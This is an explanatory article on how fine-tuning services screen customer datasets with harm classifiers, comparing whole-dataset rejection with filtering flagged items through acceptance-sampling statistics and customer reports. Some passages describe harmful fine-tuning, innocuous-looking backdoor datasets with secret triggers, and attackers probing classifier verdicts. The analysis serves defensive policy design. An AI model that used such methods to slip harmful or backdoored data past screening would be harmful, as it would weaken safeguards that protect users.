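# Rejecting whole datasets or filtering flagged items when screening fine-tuning data

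## How fine-tuning data is screened, and the basics of acceptance sampling

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a fairly small set of examples, to make it better at one job or give it a particular style. A fine-tuning service does this for paying customers. The customer uploads the examples, the service trains a model on its own machines, and the customer uses the result over the internet, often without ever receiving the weights (the numbers that make up the model). Each example, or item, is usually a prompt paired with the answer the customer wants. A hardware shop, for instance, might upload a thousand help-desk questions with its best clerk's replies.

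Fine-tuning raises the probability of whatever answers the training items contain, so an item that pairs a request for criminal help with a willing reply pushes the model towards willing replies. AI companies train their models to refuse such requests, and fine-tuning can undo some of that training. This is called *harmful fine-tuning*, whether the customer intends it or has only scraped a forum without reading it. Because the fine-tuning service hosts the weakened model and delivers its answers, it screens the data with a classifier, a program that sorts text into harmful and harmless. The classifier flags the items it scores as harmful, sometimes wrongly.

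Suppose twelve of a dataset's thousand items are flagged. The service can refuse the whole dataset because the flags exceed a limit (batch rejection), or remove the twelve and train on the other 988 (item filtering). Under a filter-then-reject rule, which combines the two, the service removes flagged items up to a limit and refuses the dataset if there are more. The service can also rely less on the data and instead judge the trained model by its behaviour, or the customer by identity and record.

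### From upload to deployment

OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a typical sequence. The customer writes and uploads a file with one example per line, then creates a training job by naming a base model, the file and a training method. When the job ends, the customer compares the new model with the old one. A file needs at least 10 examples, but OpenAI reports improvements with 50 to 100 and recommends starting with 50 good ones. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, the guide to the equivalent service on its Foundry platform, sets the same minimum but warns that 10 examples will hardly change the model, and advises using hundreds or thousands. These datasets are small enough that a few dozen items can be a sizeable share of one.

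The first checks happen at upload. Foundry automatically confirms that the file has the right format and encoding and is smaller than 512 megabytes. The companies also screen for harmful content at this stage, before training starts, but their rules differ.

Training itself takes minutes to hours. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a small subset of the model's parameters and so costs less than retraining all of them. After each full pass through the data, the service saves a checkpoint, a working copy of the model at that stage, and the customer can deploy any of the last three. If a customer pauses a job, Foundry produces a deployable checkpoint only once safety evaluations are complete.

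OpenAI runs the second check after training, in 13 categories that include hate, instructions for self-harm, advice on illicit acts and sexual content about minors. Each category has a pass threshold. If too many of the evaluated examples in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories failed.

Both companies also let customers fine-tune a model that has already been fine-tuned, which Microsoft calls continuous fine-tuning. One model can therefore be trained on several datasets, each screened separately.

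### Who offers fine-tuning in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in steps on 7 May 2026, 2 July 2026 and 6 January 2027. New users already have no access. According to an OpenAI email that a customer posted on the company's developer forum, under the heading *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, active customers can run training jobs through 6 January, and after that the platform will accept no new ones.

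Customers can keep using models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the base model, but for many of these models that date is nearly the same as the last day for new training. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), OpenAI announced on 14 October that it will remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" versions of both from its API on 14 January 2027, and that fine-tuned versions will stop working the same day. That is three months' notice, although OpenAI's own policy is to give at least six. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will be able to use the resulting model for about a week.

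Microsoft still offers fine-tuning, including for some of the same models. In February 2026 a Microsoft employee, davevoutila (2026), said in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that current customers, numbering in the hundreds, could keep training those two models on Foundry. As of May 2026, Foundry's list of models available for fine-tuning also included the GPT-4.1 family, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini and four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. That month Microsoft also moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, in which a grader scores the model's outputs, from private preview to general availability with gated access. Microsoft's *AI on Azure 101*, a guide for startups from 30 October 2026, still presents adapting a model as an ordinary option.

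The other services that are clearly growing work with open-weight models. Tinker, the fine-tuning product of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, opened in October 2025 with 14 models. The company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) reports more than 20 additions since, and the largest model in the line-up has a trillion parameters. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises the same kind of arrangement for the Chinese models Qwen, GLM and Kimi, in which the customer writes the training loop and owns the finished model, while the company runs the hardware.

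This shift affects screening in two ways. First, when a company refuses a dataset for a closed model such as GPT-5, the customer can train that model only through another licensed host, but with an open-weight model the customer can download the weights and train them on rented machines. A refusal then adds delay and expense but doesn't prevent the training. Second, on Tinker the customer's own code sends training examples to the service in a series of calls and requests weight updates as it goes, so the provider doesn't need to hold a complete file before training starts. A provider with this design could still screen examples as they arrive, but to reject a whole dataset it would first have to decide where one dataset ends and the next begins.

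### Lots, samples and two kinds of risk

Factories faced the same decision long before software companies. A delivery of a thousand relays might include some bad ones, and someone had to accept or reject it. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, worked out the arithmetic for the Bell telephone system. Their unit is the lot, the collection of pieces that a producer submits together; a fine-tuning dataset is a lot in this sense. An inspector draws a random sample from the lot, tests each piece as good or bad, and counts the bad ones. If the count is no higher than an agreed *acceptance number*, c, the inspector accepts the lot. Otherwise, the inspector tests all the remaining pieces.

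In their worked example, each lot has 1,000 pieces. The buyer tolerates at most 5 percent defective, or 50 bad pieces, and wants no more than a 10 percent chance of accepting a lot that bad. The producer's normal output is 1 percent defective. The plan that meets the buyer's requirement with the least inspection is a sample of 130 pieces with c = 3. Some good lots fail the sample test and need full inspection. Including those lots, the inspector checks an average of 164 pieces per lot instead of 1,000.

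The general name for this is acceptance sampling. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as a middle ground between inspecting nothing and inspecting everything, for use when testing destroys the item or when inspecting every item would cost too much or take too long. The standard example is the US military's testing of bullets in the Second World War, where testing every bullet would have left none to ship. The method is older than this example, which NIST calls the original application. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) dates the development of its two schemes to 1924 and 1927 and describes extensive use since.

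An inspector who sees only a sample of a lot can make two kinds of error. *Consumer's risk* is the probability of accepting a lot that is exactly as bad as the tolerance allows, and *producer's risk* is the probability of rejecting a lot of the producer's ordinary quality. A fine-tuning service's customer is the producer in these terms, because the customer submits the lot, and the service is the consumer. Consumer's risk is therefore the probability that the service trains on a harmful dataset (false acceptance), and producer's risk is the probability that it turns away a harmless one (false rejection).

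Dodge and Romig admitted in 1929 that buyers would rather be promised that only a small share of the lots they receive are bad. Nobody could promise that without knowing how often bad lots occur, so they defined the risk only for a lot that is already bad. Similarly, a fine-tuning service cannot calculate what share of the datasets it refuses are harmful from its two error rates alone. It also needs to know how many of its customers send harmful data.

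Lowering one of the two risks tends to raise the other, but in a factory a larger sample can ease this conflict. A 1941 table illustrates this by comparing sampling plans for lots of 1,000 items. All the plans give the buyer the same protection, a 10 percent chance of accepting a lot that is 3 percent defective. The producer's ordinary output is 0.45 percent defective.

| Sample size | Acceptance number | Ordinary lots that fail the sample (producer's risk) |
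|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% |
| 125 | 1 | 10.9% |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% |
| 250 | 4 | 0.6% |

An inspector who takes a small sample and allows no defects will reject more than a quarter of ordinary lots. Inspecting more pieces and allowing a few defects can bring that share below 1 percent without weakening the buyer's protection against bad lots.

Dodge and Romig also described a two-stage version called double sampling. The inspector accepts the lot if the first sample has few defects, inspects the whole lot if it has many, and takes a second sample if the number is in between. A service that sends borderline datasets to a human reviewer would be doing something similar.

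The full behaviour of a plan appears in its *operating characteristic curve*, which plots the probability of acceptance against the share of defectives in the lot. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works one out for a sample of 52 with c = 3. If a share p of a large lot is defective, the number of bad pieces in a sample of n follows the binomial distribution, and the lot passes with probability

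P(accept) = sum over k from 0 to c of [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k).

A lot with 1 percent defective items passes 99.8 percent of the time, a lot with 5 percent passes 73.9 percent of the time, and a lot with 10 percent still passes 22.3 percent of the time. A perfect inspection would accept every lot within the tolerance and refuse every lot beyond it. When only a sample is inspected, the probability of acceptance falls gradually as the defect rate rises.

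In *rectifying inspection*, the inspector tests every remaining piece in a failed lot and replaces the bad ones instead of sending the lot back. The outgoing goods are then a mixture of accepted lots, which still contain their defects, and failed lots, which are now clean. The average share of defectives in this mixture is the *average outgoing quality*. According to NIST's figures for the same sample of 52 and lots of 10,000 pieces, 2.8 percent of outgoing pieces are defective when 3 percent of incoming pieces are. The outgoing share peaks at 3.7 percent, when the incoming share is 6 percent. It then falls because nearly every lot fails and the inspector cleans it. When 12 percent of incoming pieces are defective, only 1.4 percent of outgoing pieces are. The peak is the *average outgoing quality limit*, which a buyer can rely on without knowing anything about the producer.

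Item filtering is a form of rectifying inspection, applied to every lot whether or not the lot fails a test. The fine-tuning service usually discards the bad items without replacing them, a variant that Dodge and Romig allowed for and thought harmless when defects are rare. Batch rejection instead returns the whole lot to the producer. Dodge and Romig treated the choice between the two as immaterial to their calculation, because the same amount of inspection is needed whether the buyer or the producer removes the defects. For fine-tuning, this choice is the main point in dispute, because the producer who would remove the harmful items may be the person who put them in.

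### What changes when software reads every item

None of NIST's three reasons for sampling applies to a text file, because a classifier can read items quickly and cheaply without using them up. A fine-tuning service can therefore inspect every item in every dataset, which removes the error that concerned Dodge and Romig, that a sample may by chance differ from the whole lot.

Screening every item removes sampling error, but the classifier can still make mistakes. Dodge and Romig assumed in 1941 that inspection "never overlooks a defect". That is nearly true of a gauge on a metal part, but a classifier that has to decide whether a question about drug doses comes from a nurse or a poisoner will flag some harmless items and miss some harmful ones. Full inspection of a dataset therefore gives the number of flagged items, while the number of harmful items remains unknown. With the 1941 table,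 an inspector could lower one risk without raising the other by drawing a larger sample. A service that already reads everything can't do that. It can change the acceptance number, which lowers one risk but raises the other, or it can get a better classifier.

In a factory, failed lots come out of rectification with no defects, which is why the outgoing quality curve turns down again after its peak. But a dataset cleaned with a fallible classifier still contains the bad items the classifier missed, and there are more of these when the original dataset was worse.

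Dodge and Romig also asked that each lot consist of pieces made under the same essential conditions, and advised against grouping batches likely to differ in quality. A customer who assembles a dataset doesn't have to meet this assumption and can combine any items.

Sampling in the original sense still applies after training, because a trained model can produce an unlimited number of answers and no one can inspect them all. OpenAI's check after training, which evaluates a set of examples and sets a limit on failures in each category, is effectively an acceptance sampling plan, so its result again depends partly on which answers happen to be sampled.

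### Counting flags: a model and a base example

A small model is enough to compare the rules. A dataset has N items, of which M are truly harmful. The classifier flags a harmful item with probability d, the *catch rate*, and a harmless item with probability f, the *false-flag rate*. The number of flags is then

X = Binomial(M, d) + Binomial(N − M, f),

where Binomial(m, q) is the number of successes in m independent tries that each succeed with probability q. The first term counts correct flags and the second counts false ones. The service sees only their sum. On average X equals Md + (N − M)f.

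Under batch rejection, the service refuses the dataset if X exceeds the acceptance number c, and otherwise trains on all of it, including the flagged items. Under item filtering, it drops the flagged items and trains on the rest, which still contains the harmful items that the classifier missed. There are M(1 − d) of these *residual harmful items* on average.

The base example uses N = 1,000, d = 0.9 and f = 0.005, so the classifier catches 90% of harmful items and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. These are round numbers for illustration and don't describe any particular company's classifier.

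A perfectly harmless dataset draws 5 flags on average. Under a rule of zero tolerance, c = 0, it gets through only if all 1,000 items escape a false flag, and the probability of that is 0.995 multiplied by itself a thousand times, or about 0.7 percent. The service would refuse some 99 percent of its innocent customers. With c = 10 it refuses about 1.4 percent of them. (This uses the Poisson distribution as a stand-in for the binomial, a shortcut that Dodge and Romig also took for small defect rates; the exact value is 1.35.)

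If the dataset contains 50 harmful items, the same number as in the lot from 1929, the classifier raises on average 45 correct flags and nearly 5 false ones. The total varies by about 3 either way between such datasets, so a total of 10 or fewer is practically impossible, and the rule with c = 10 almost surely rejects the dataset. Item filtering removes 45 of the harmful items on average and leaves 5, which reduces the harmful share of the data from 5 percent to about half a percent. The chance that the classifier catches all 50 is 0.9 to the fiftieth power, or about one in two hundred. In 97 percent of cases, between one and nine harmful items remain.

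A dataset with fifty harmful items is an easy case for batch rejection, but datasets with fewer are harder. The third column below gives the operating characteristic curve of the rule with c = 10, and the last two give the average number of harmful items that reach training per submitted dataset.

| Harmful items (M) | Average flags | Accepted with c = 10 | Reaching training: batch rejection | Reaching training: item filtering |
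|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 98.6% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 94% | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 69% | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 14.0 | 6.5% | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 18.4 | 0.02% | under 0.01 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 49.8 | practically never | practically 0 | 5.0 |

The column for batch rejection rises and then falls, like NIST's outgoing quality curve. It peaks at five harmful items, where the rule still accepts most datasets and the model trains on everything in them, and then drops quickly toward zero. The column for filtering rises in proportion to M. So filtering does better on datasets with few harmful items, but batch rejection overtakes it as the number grows, in this example somewhere just below ten.

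The filter-then-reject rule does at least as well on this measure as either batch rejection or filtering alone, because it refuses every dataset that batch rejection refuses and filters the ones it accepts. However, it also refuses the same 1.4 percent of harmless datasets. Setting c = 10 does not suit datasets of every size. A harmless dataset of 10,000 items would draw 50 flags on average, so the same rule would refuse it almost every time.

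All the rejection figures depend on the assumption that the classifier's errors are independent and that d and f are the same for every item. Real errors probably cluster. Suppose the false-flag rate is 0.002 for nine customers in ten, who write about subjects the classifier handles well, and 0.032 for the tenth, who runs a poison-control line or a security firm. The average is still 0.005, but the rule with c = 10 now rejects almost no datasets from the first group and almost all from the second. False rejections rise from 1.4 percent to about 10 percent, and nearly all of them fall on the second group.

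Misses can also cluster. If the 50 harmful items are variations on a single request, the classifier may catch all of them or none. If it has a 90 percent chance of catching them all, batch rejection works about 90 percent of the time, rather than almost always, as it would if misses were independent. Filtering still leaves 5 harmful items on average, because the average doesn't depend on whether misses are independent, but it leaves none 90 percent of the time and all 50 the other 10 percent.

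## The case for rejecting the whole dataset

OpenAI and Microsoft both reject text datasets whole. A customer whose GPT-4o mini job failed posted OpenAI's message on the company's developer forum, in the thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*. According to the message, the file either "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or "attempts to create model outputs" that violate them. "Too many" implies that OpenAI would have accepted some smaller number, so it has an acceptance number in Dodge and Romig's sense. OpenAI doesn't publish that number or say whether the limit is a count or a share of the file. The second ground is about the apparent purpose of the data and has no counterpart in acceptance sampling. Because the message doesn't specify which ground applied, a customer can't tell whether the file was slightly over a limit or looked designed to produce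 a harmful model.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes how its Azure service checks data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm before training starts. If the service detects harmful content above a set severity level, the job fails. Microsoft doesn't charge for the failed job. It tells the customer which types of harm were detected and asks them to "fix the data and try again". Customers can't change the severity thresholds.

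Read literally, this sets an acceptance number of zero for severe items. In the base example, where the classifier wrongly flagged one in 200 harmless items, that rule rejected 99 percent of harmless datasets. For a harmless dataset of 1,000 items to pass 95 percent of the time, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless item in 20,000. Setting a high severity threshold is one way to reach that rate, but it lets milder harmful material pass.

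Azure's actual messages have contained slightly more than the documentation describes. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, posted one from October 2024 with a heading for the harmful lines and nothing under it. By February 2025 the format had changed. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, quoted a message with a figure, "violence (70)", apparently the number of flagged items, followed by an empty space for sample line numbers. Two posts aren't enough to tell whether the blanks are policy or a bug, but the field for line numbers suggests that Microsoft at some point meant to fill it.

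Microsoft's page on the rule mentions only GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Open Skill Index's *Agent-Skills microsoft-foundry-classic*, a catalogue of documentation links, now lists the page under "Foundry classic". Microsoft's 2026 guide to fine-tuning on Foundry still refers to safety evaluations, but its data preparation instructions don't repeat the limit on harmful text, so it is unclear whether the thresholds have changed.

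### Doubt about the submitter

The classifier in the base example would flag about 5 items in a harmless dataset. If it flags 50, about 45 of them are probably harmful, and it has probably missed about 5 more harmful items. The larger worry is that someone who put 45 harmful items into a file on purpose may also have included kinds that the classifier can't recognise at all.

A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes training examples of this kind, which are not explicitly harmful and which moderation tools did not flag. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that an entire dataset can look harmless, and that the resulting model can also look harmless in evaluation until someone uses a trigger that only the attacker knows. A service that drops the 45 items and trains on the rest is relying on its classifier to have judged hundreds of other items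 correctly, when it now has good reason to distrust the customer who supplied them.

The 70 flags in Ayala's message were in the validation file, a set of held-out examples the service uses to measure how well training is going. The model doesn't learn from those examples, so keeping harmful text out of training is no reason to refuse a job over them. They could still be evidence about the customer, so the refusal fits this reasoning better than any other, though Microsoft may just run the same check on every file. A customer in the OpenAI forum thread *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs* reports that OpenAI also sometimes refuses jobs over the validation file.

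In manufacturing, buyers carried this kind of suspicion from one lot to the next. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) requires tightened inspection when two of five or fewer consecutive lots fail. Normal inspection resumes after five consecutive lots pass. If five lots fail under tightened inspection, the buyer stops using the procedure until the supplier takes corrective action. NIST quotes the statistician Ed Schilling, who considered a whole scheme of sampling plans more powerful than a single plan used alone.

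A fine-tuning service could do the same by taking past refusals into account, but Azure's evaluation apparently doesn't. Microsoft says the evaluation does not store the training data and keeps only the final assessment of whether the model is deployable. That is good for customers' privacy, but a customer whose data failed yesterday would face the same check today as anyone else.

The military standard also has a rule for lots that the inspector samples while the supplier is still assembling them. The parties fix the lot size beforehand. If the defects reach the rejection number early, the inspector rejects everything completed so far, and the supplier must find and correct the cause before starting a new lot. A service like Tinker, where training examples arrive in a stream, is in roughly the same situation. Such a service could agree on the number of items in advance, count flags as they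 arrive, and discard the partly trained weights if the count passes the limit.

One weakness of suspecting the submitter is that the suspicion depends on flags. The innocuous-looking dataset in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* would raise few or none, and both batch rejection and filtering would let it through. Flags can also reflect a customer's subject more than their intentions. The academic who started the OpenAI thread was training a model to classify political discourse, and the data contained crude language because political debate does.

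How much we can infer from flagged items about the rest of a dataset also depends on where the items came from. In a factory, defects in one part of a lot are evidence about the rest because one process made all the pieces. A dataset scraped from one forum is fairly similar. But if a customer has merged the scrape with in-house product questions, flags on the forum posts are very little evidence about the product questions. Whether flags are any evidence at all about unflagged items depends on what the service already knew about its customers, as a later section explains.

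### Making the supplier pay for the cleaning

Batch rejection leaves the work of cleaning to the customer, which the founders of sampling inspection saw as a benefit. In 1929 Dodge and Romig pointed out that poor quality automatically led to more inspection, which raised the producer's costs and gave the producer a reason to remove "the causes of trouble". By 1941 they reported from experience that this worked. Whether a buyer rejected lots that failed the sample or a manufacturer used the tables in its own plant, the plan forced corrective action whenever quality slipped. They called clearing finished lots a "curative" technique and this pressure on manufacturing a "preventive" one. Because of the pressure, they expected the long-run share of defectives to rarely exceed half the average outgoing quality limit, which is about 1.9 percent for the NIST plan with a limit of 3.7 percent.

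They gave no figures to support that expectation, and their experience came from the Bell System, where maker and buyer often belonged to the same organisation. The mechanism is still plausible, and it applies to fine-tuning too. A customer who scraped a forum without reading it knows where the data came from and can leave out the worst boards or rewrite the answers, while the service can only delete items. If the service quietly deletes the bad items every time, the customer has no reason to be more careful with the next upload.

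Filtering and batch rejection differ even more in the incentives they create for a hostile customer who wants a large amount of harmful data in one training job. In the base example, adding harmful items always gets a few more past a filter, but under batch rejection it soon gets the whole dataset refused.

All of this assumes that the supplier can find the defects. Dodge and Romig advised making inspection findings available to the people directly responsible for manufacturing. Under one US military specification, *MIL-C-50735(MU)* (1973), a rejected lot was screened for every defective characteristic, the defective units were removed or corrected, and the lot was submitted again. Unless the contract provided otherwise, the contractor also supplied and maintained the inspection equipment, so it had the equipment to look for defects itself.

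Fine-tuning customers don't have the tool that providers use to screen their data. When the academic with the political data asked for help, OpenAI's support staff recommended checking the data with the Moderation API, OpenAI's classifier for developers. Another customer in the same thread removed the 17 items out of 900 that it flagged and was refused again with the same message. In *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files*, a customer had removed every flagged item before uploading and was also refused. The customers who started *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* and *Fine-tuning blocked* had found nothing to remove, and the second reported that the same dataset trained on GPT-3.5 without trouble. On Azure, Cohen also cleaned a dataset with OpenAI's tool and was refused.

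Some of these datasets may well have deserved refusal, since nobody else in these threads inspected the data and the forum attracts people with complaints. The posts are better evidence that the public classifier passes files that the private check refuses, which several customers found independently. This makes the public classifier a poor guide to repairing a refused dataset. The private check's verdicts may also change over time. The customer in *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs* says that OpenAI was refusing data it had accepted in earlier jobs.

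Microsoft said in its announcement of GPT-4 fine-tuning that it names the harm categories so that customers can adjust their data before proceeding. A category narrows the search, but the customer still has to find the flagged items. At half a minute per item, reading through 1,000 items takes more than eight hours, whereas checking 50 listed items takes 25 minutes. Someone who believes that a crude political tweet is harmless will also fail to recognize it as the problem. One customer in the OpenAI thread, after resorting to trial and error, wrote, "We can not fix what we can not detect".

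One customer training a model on images was willing to fix the data and only needed to know where to look. In *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, wguo6358 could not understand why OpenAI was rejecting most of a set of photographs of industrial settings. An OpenAI employee looked up the file and listed twelve positions to examine. The customer then concluded, as they had begun to suspect, that the pictures accidentally included human faces, which OpenAI's rules forbid.

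### Training on the data the customer chose

Item filtering gives customers a model trained on a different dataset from the one they uploaded. The difference is sometimes trivial, but it mattered to the academic in the OpenAI thread, who had already run the same task on GPT-3.5 and wanted to compare models. Dropping a lot of the data would have made the new model "no longer comparable" with the old one. Ayala, who was training a classifier, wrote that the flagged items were essential to it.

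Classifiers are the clearest case. Suppose a company wants a model that recognises violent posts, and uploads 500 violent posts labelled "violent" and 500 ordinary ones labelled "harmless". Training on these would teach the model to label posts, which is not dangerous, but the screen might flag 450 of the violent ones. If the service removes them, violent posts fall from half of the dataset to 9 percent, and the resulting model will probably label too many violent posts "harmless". If nobody tells the company what happened, it may use that model to protect its users. Rejecting the whole dataset is annoying for the company, but it then knows that it has no model, and on Azure it has paid nothing.

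This is a good argument against silent filtering but a weaker one for refusal, because the service could instead tell the customer how many items it proposes to remove and ask whether to go ahead. Someone with a thousand help-desk questions would probably agree to lose twelve, while Ayala would decline. Refusal also doesn't preserve the customer's dataset, since a customer who follows OpenAI's advice will modify or remove items until the file passes, and may end up with much the same data a filter would have left. But the customer at least makes those choices knowingly, and can rewrite an answer or rebalance the labels.

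Ayala's case also shows that the current rules allow few exceptions. Microsoft had already allowed the organisation to modify the content filters on its deployed models, but that permission does not cover the training check, whose thresholds are separate and fixed.

### One verdict instead of a thousand

A service that returns a verdict on every item shows a hostile customer far more about what its classifier catches and misses than one that only accepts or refuses the whole dataset. A yes or no conveys at most one bit. Naming any combination of Azure's four harm types conveys up to four bits, and a count of flagged items in a dataset of 1,000 adds up to about ten more for each type. A separate verdict on each of the 1,000 items could convey as much as 1,000 bits. The real amounts are smaller because most verdicts are predictable, but the gap remains large.

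OpenAI has given this reason itself. Replying to wguo6358, the employee said the company had kept its error messages "intentionally vague at first to prevent abuse" and was working to make them more specific. According to a later reply in the thread, OpenAI would give customers some reasons for removing images, but could not say exactly which images it had skipped unless they were bad enough to block the whole file.

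That exchange also weakens this argument for rejecting whole datasets. With images, OpenAI leaves out the offending items, trains on the rest and doesn't disclose which ones it removed. A service therefore doesn't have to reject a whole dataset to keep secret which items it flagged. If the customer can resubmit, rejection also gives them a new verdict with each attempt (how much that matters is covered in the section on spreading harmful data over several datasets).

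How much harm secrecy does depends on how it affects honest customers. If the public Moderation API matched the private check exactly, customers could use it to clean their files reliably, but attackers could also test theirs freely. Keeping the two different protects the private check, but it is also the most likely reason so many honest attempts at cleaning fail.

A person can partly avoid this dilemma, as the OpenAI employee did by looking at one customer's file and disclosing the flagged positions only to that customer. The employee had a job number and a plausible account of what the pictures showed, and could judge whether the request made sense. This kind of review is slow, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have offered it consistently. One post in the text thread reports waiting a month without a reply from either the researcher-access team or the safety team.

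### Flagged items in accepted datasets

Pure batch rejection, unlike the filter-then-reject rule, leaves the flagged items in the datasets that the service accepts.

Neither company's documentation makes clear whether it removes flagged text from the datasets it accepts or trains on it. Microsoft's *Troubleshooting for Azure OpenAI fine-tuning* says that the service skips images containing people, faces or CAPTCHAs, but describes no such removal for text, and the page on safety evaluation doesn't say what happens to harmful text below the severity limit. OpenAI's refusal message covers files with too many violations, but not what happens to the violations in a file with fewer. The closest evidence is a post in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* by a customer who had successfully trained on some examples that the Moderation API flagged. But OpenAI's private check appears to be a different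 classifier and may never have flagged those examples, so the post doesn't show that OpenAI knowingly trains on flagged text.

A service that trains on flagged text could switch to the filter-then-reject rule without refusing any more customers. In the base example, if an accepted dataset began with five harmful items, an average of 0.6 would then reach training instead of all five, but filtering would also remove about four harmless items. The switch would therefore change the customer's data, so anyone who defends batch rejection because it leaves the dataset intact has to accept training on items that the service's own classifier has flagged.

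## The case for filtering flagged items

OpenAI rejects text files whole but filters images. According to OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning*, the company scans a customer's images before training, excludes any that show people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to tell humans from programs), and trains on the rest. In the forum thread *We've added support for vision fine-tuning*, a customer who had uploaded manga drawings of fictional characters posted a notice that 13 examples had been skipped for containing faces or people and would not be used for training. The service therefore seems to drop the whole example, including its text. An example can hold up to ten images, so a customer may lose nine usable images and the answer that went with them because of one face in the background.

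OpenAI skips flagged images only up to a limit, which it hasn't published. In October 2024, a customer training on Pokémon pictures reported in *Vision Finetuning failure* that the job had failed because "too many images were skipped due to moderation". OpenAI thus skips images of faces and CAPTCHAs but rejects the job if there are too many. An employee said in wguo6358's thread that worse images, those "outright in violation", block the entire file.

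Microsoft's version of filtering limits how many examples can be skipped. In *Training file*, Hassan K (2025) posted an Azure error for a dataset of engineering documents and equipment photographs, in which the skipped examples had exceeded "the maximum allowed 200 limit". The error listed 889 files that were not images, 35 that were too large, 131 with CAPTCHAs, 6 with faces and 1 with people, for a total of 924 format errors and 138 moderation skips. Since 138 is below 200, the limit can't apply to moderation skips alone, and it appears to count both kinds together. Microsoft's troubleshooting guide lists the reasons for skipping but gives no limit, so the figure of 200 rests on one customer's error message from March 2025.

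A corrupt image file is not evidence of a customer's intentions, so a limit that counts corrupt files along with faces looks more like a check on data quality than a response to suspicion. The limit also protects the customer. Hassan K reported that the errors affected about a third of the training data. Without a limit, the service would have trained a model on the other two thirds and charged for it.

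If the limit is 200 skipped examples for every dataset, it is much stricter for large datasets than for small ones. Microsoft accepts up to 50,000 examples with images in one file. A customer with 1,000 examples could lose a fifth of them and still get a model, while a customer with 50,000 would be refused after losing 0.4 percent. One participant in wguo6358's thread estimated that OpenAI had wrongly skipped about 100 of 22,000 images, or roughly 0.5 percent, which is also the false-flag rate in the base example. At that rate, a harmless file of 50,000 examples would have about 250 skips and would nearly always be refused.

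OpenAI's image rule has little time left, because OpenAI is winding down the whole fine-tuning platform.

### Skipping, blurring and silence

A service that finds a face in a photograph could blur the face and keep the example. An OpenAI employee told customers in wguo6358's thread that the company had weighed blurring against skipping the example, a "tough tradeoff", and preferred skipping because it wanted "fewer surprises for why a fine-tuned model might perform poorly". Blurring produced such surprises more often. The employee didn't explain why, but a blur could hide details that the customer's answer mentions. If the answer reads "a worker wearing safety goggles" and the blur covers the goggles, the model learns to describe things it can't see. Skipping makes the dataset smaller but leaves every remaining example as the customer wrote it.

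The employee did not say why OpenAI would not identify the skipped examples. OpenAI said it kept its error messages vague to prevent abuse, which could also explain this refusal.

Customers who aren't told which examples were skipped still face some of the surprise that skipping was meant to avoid. If they know only that 13 examples are missing, they can't tell whether those were scattered at random or were the only pictures of one product. The public Moderation API can't identify these examples because it has no category for faces, people or CAPTCHAs, as another customer in *We've added support for vision fine-tuning* discovered after running it on skipped images. A person can look through photographs for faces, but drawings are harder to check because OpenAI counts cartoon characters as people, and a customer can't tell how human a character has to look before the classifier flags it.

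OpenAI doesn't explain why it filters images and refuses text. A likely reason is that flagged text gives it more reason to distrust the customer. People turn up by accident in photographs of factories, shops and streets, so a flagged face is almost no reason for suspicion, while a willing answer to a request for criminal help is a stronger one. If that is the reason, filtering suits defects that honest customers commonly introduce, and it could also suit text when the flags are for swearing in scraped forum posts rather than for bomb-making instructions.

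### What Google and Amazon publish

Google's tuning service also drops examples, and it gives the customer more information about them. For each job, Google Cloud reports the number of dropped examples, a partial sample of their positions in the file, and the reason each sampled example was dropped. It lists too many tokens, an invalid image and too many images as possible reasons, followed by "etc.", but doesn't mention harmful content. Google Cloud's *Prepare supervised fine-tuning data for Gemini models* covers the file format in detail and advises customers to start with 100 examples, but it doesn't state any rule about harmful examples.

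Google and OpenAI treat pictures of people differently. The sample training answer in Google Cloud's *Image tuning* describes a man in a denim jacket standing on a road, an image that OpenAI would skip. The same guide gives image moderation as a possible use for tuning. A harm filter would obstruct that use because the customer has to upload harmful pictures.

Amazon's published material on fine-tuning is mostly about format and access. AWS's *How do I resolve errors when I fine-tune models on Amazon Bedrock?* covers permissions, regions, file structure and image dimensions, but has no entry for harmful content. For Amazon's own Nova models, AWS's *Data preparation* recommends running a validation script before submitting a job to catch formatting problems. Amazon may screen for harm without describing it in these guides.

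Google's partial sample would also work for harm flags. Showing 10 of 60 removed examples is usually enough for a customer to work out what went wrong, and it reveals much less to an attacker than a full list would.

### What filtering saves

The main argument for filtering is that most of a flagged dataset is usually harmless, and batch rejection discards all of it. In the base example, the rule that allows ten flags nearly always rejects a dataset with ten harmful items and 990 harmless ones. On average, 0.7 harmful items still reach training under this rule, compared with 1.0 under filtering, which removes only about five harmless items. Batch rejection therefore keeps out about 0.3 more harmful items on average than filtering does, but discards over 900 more harmless ones.

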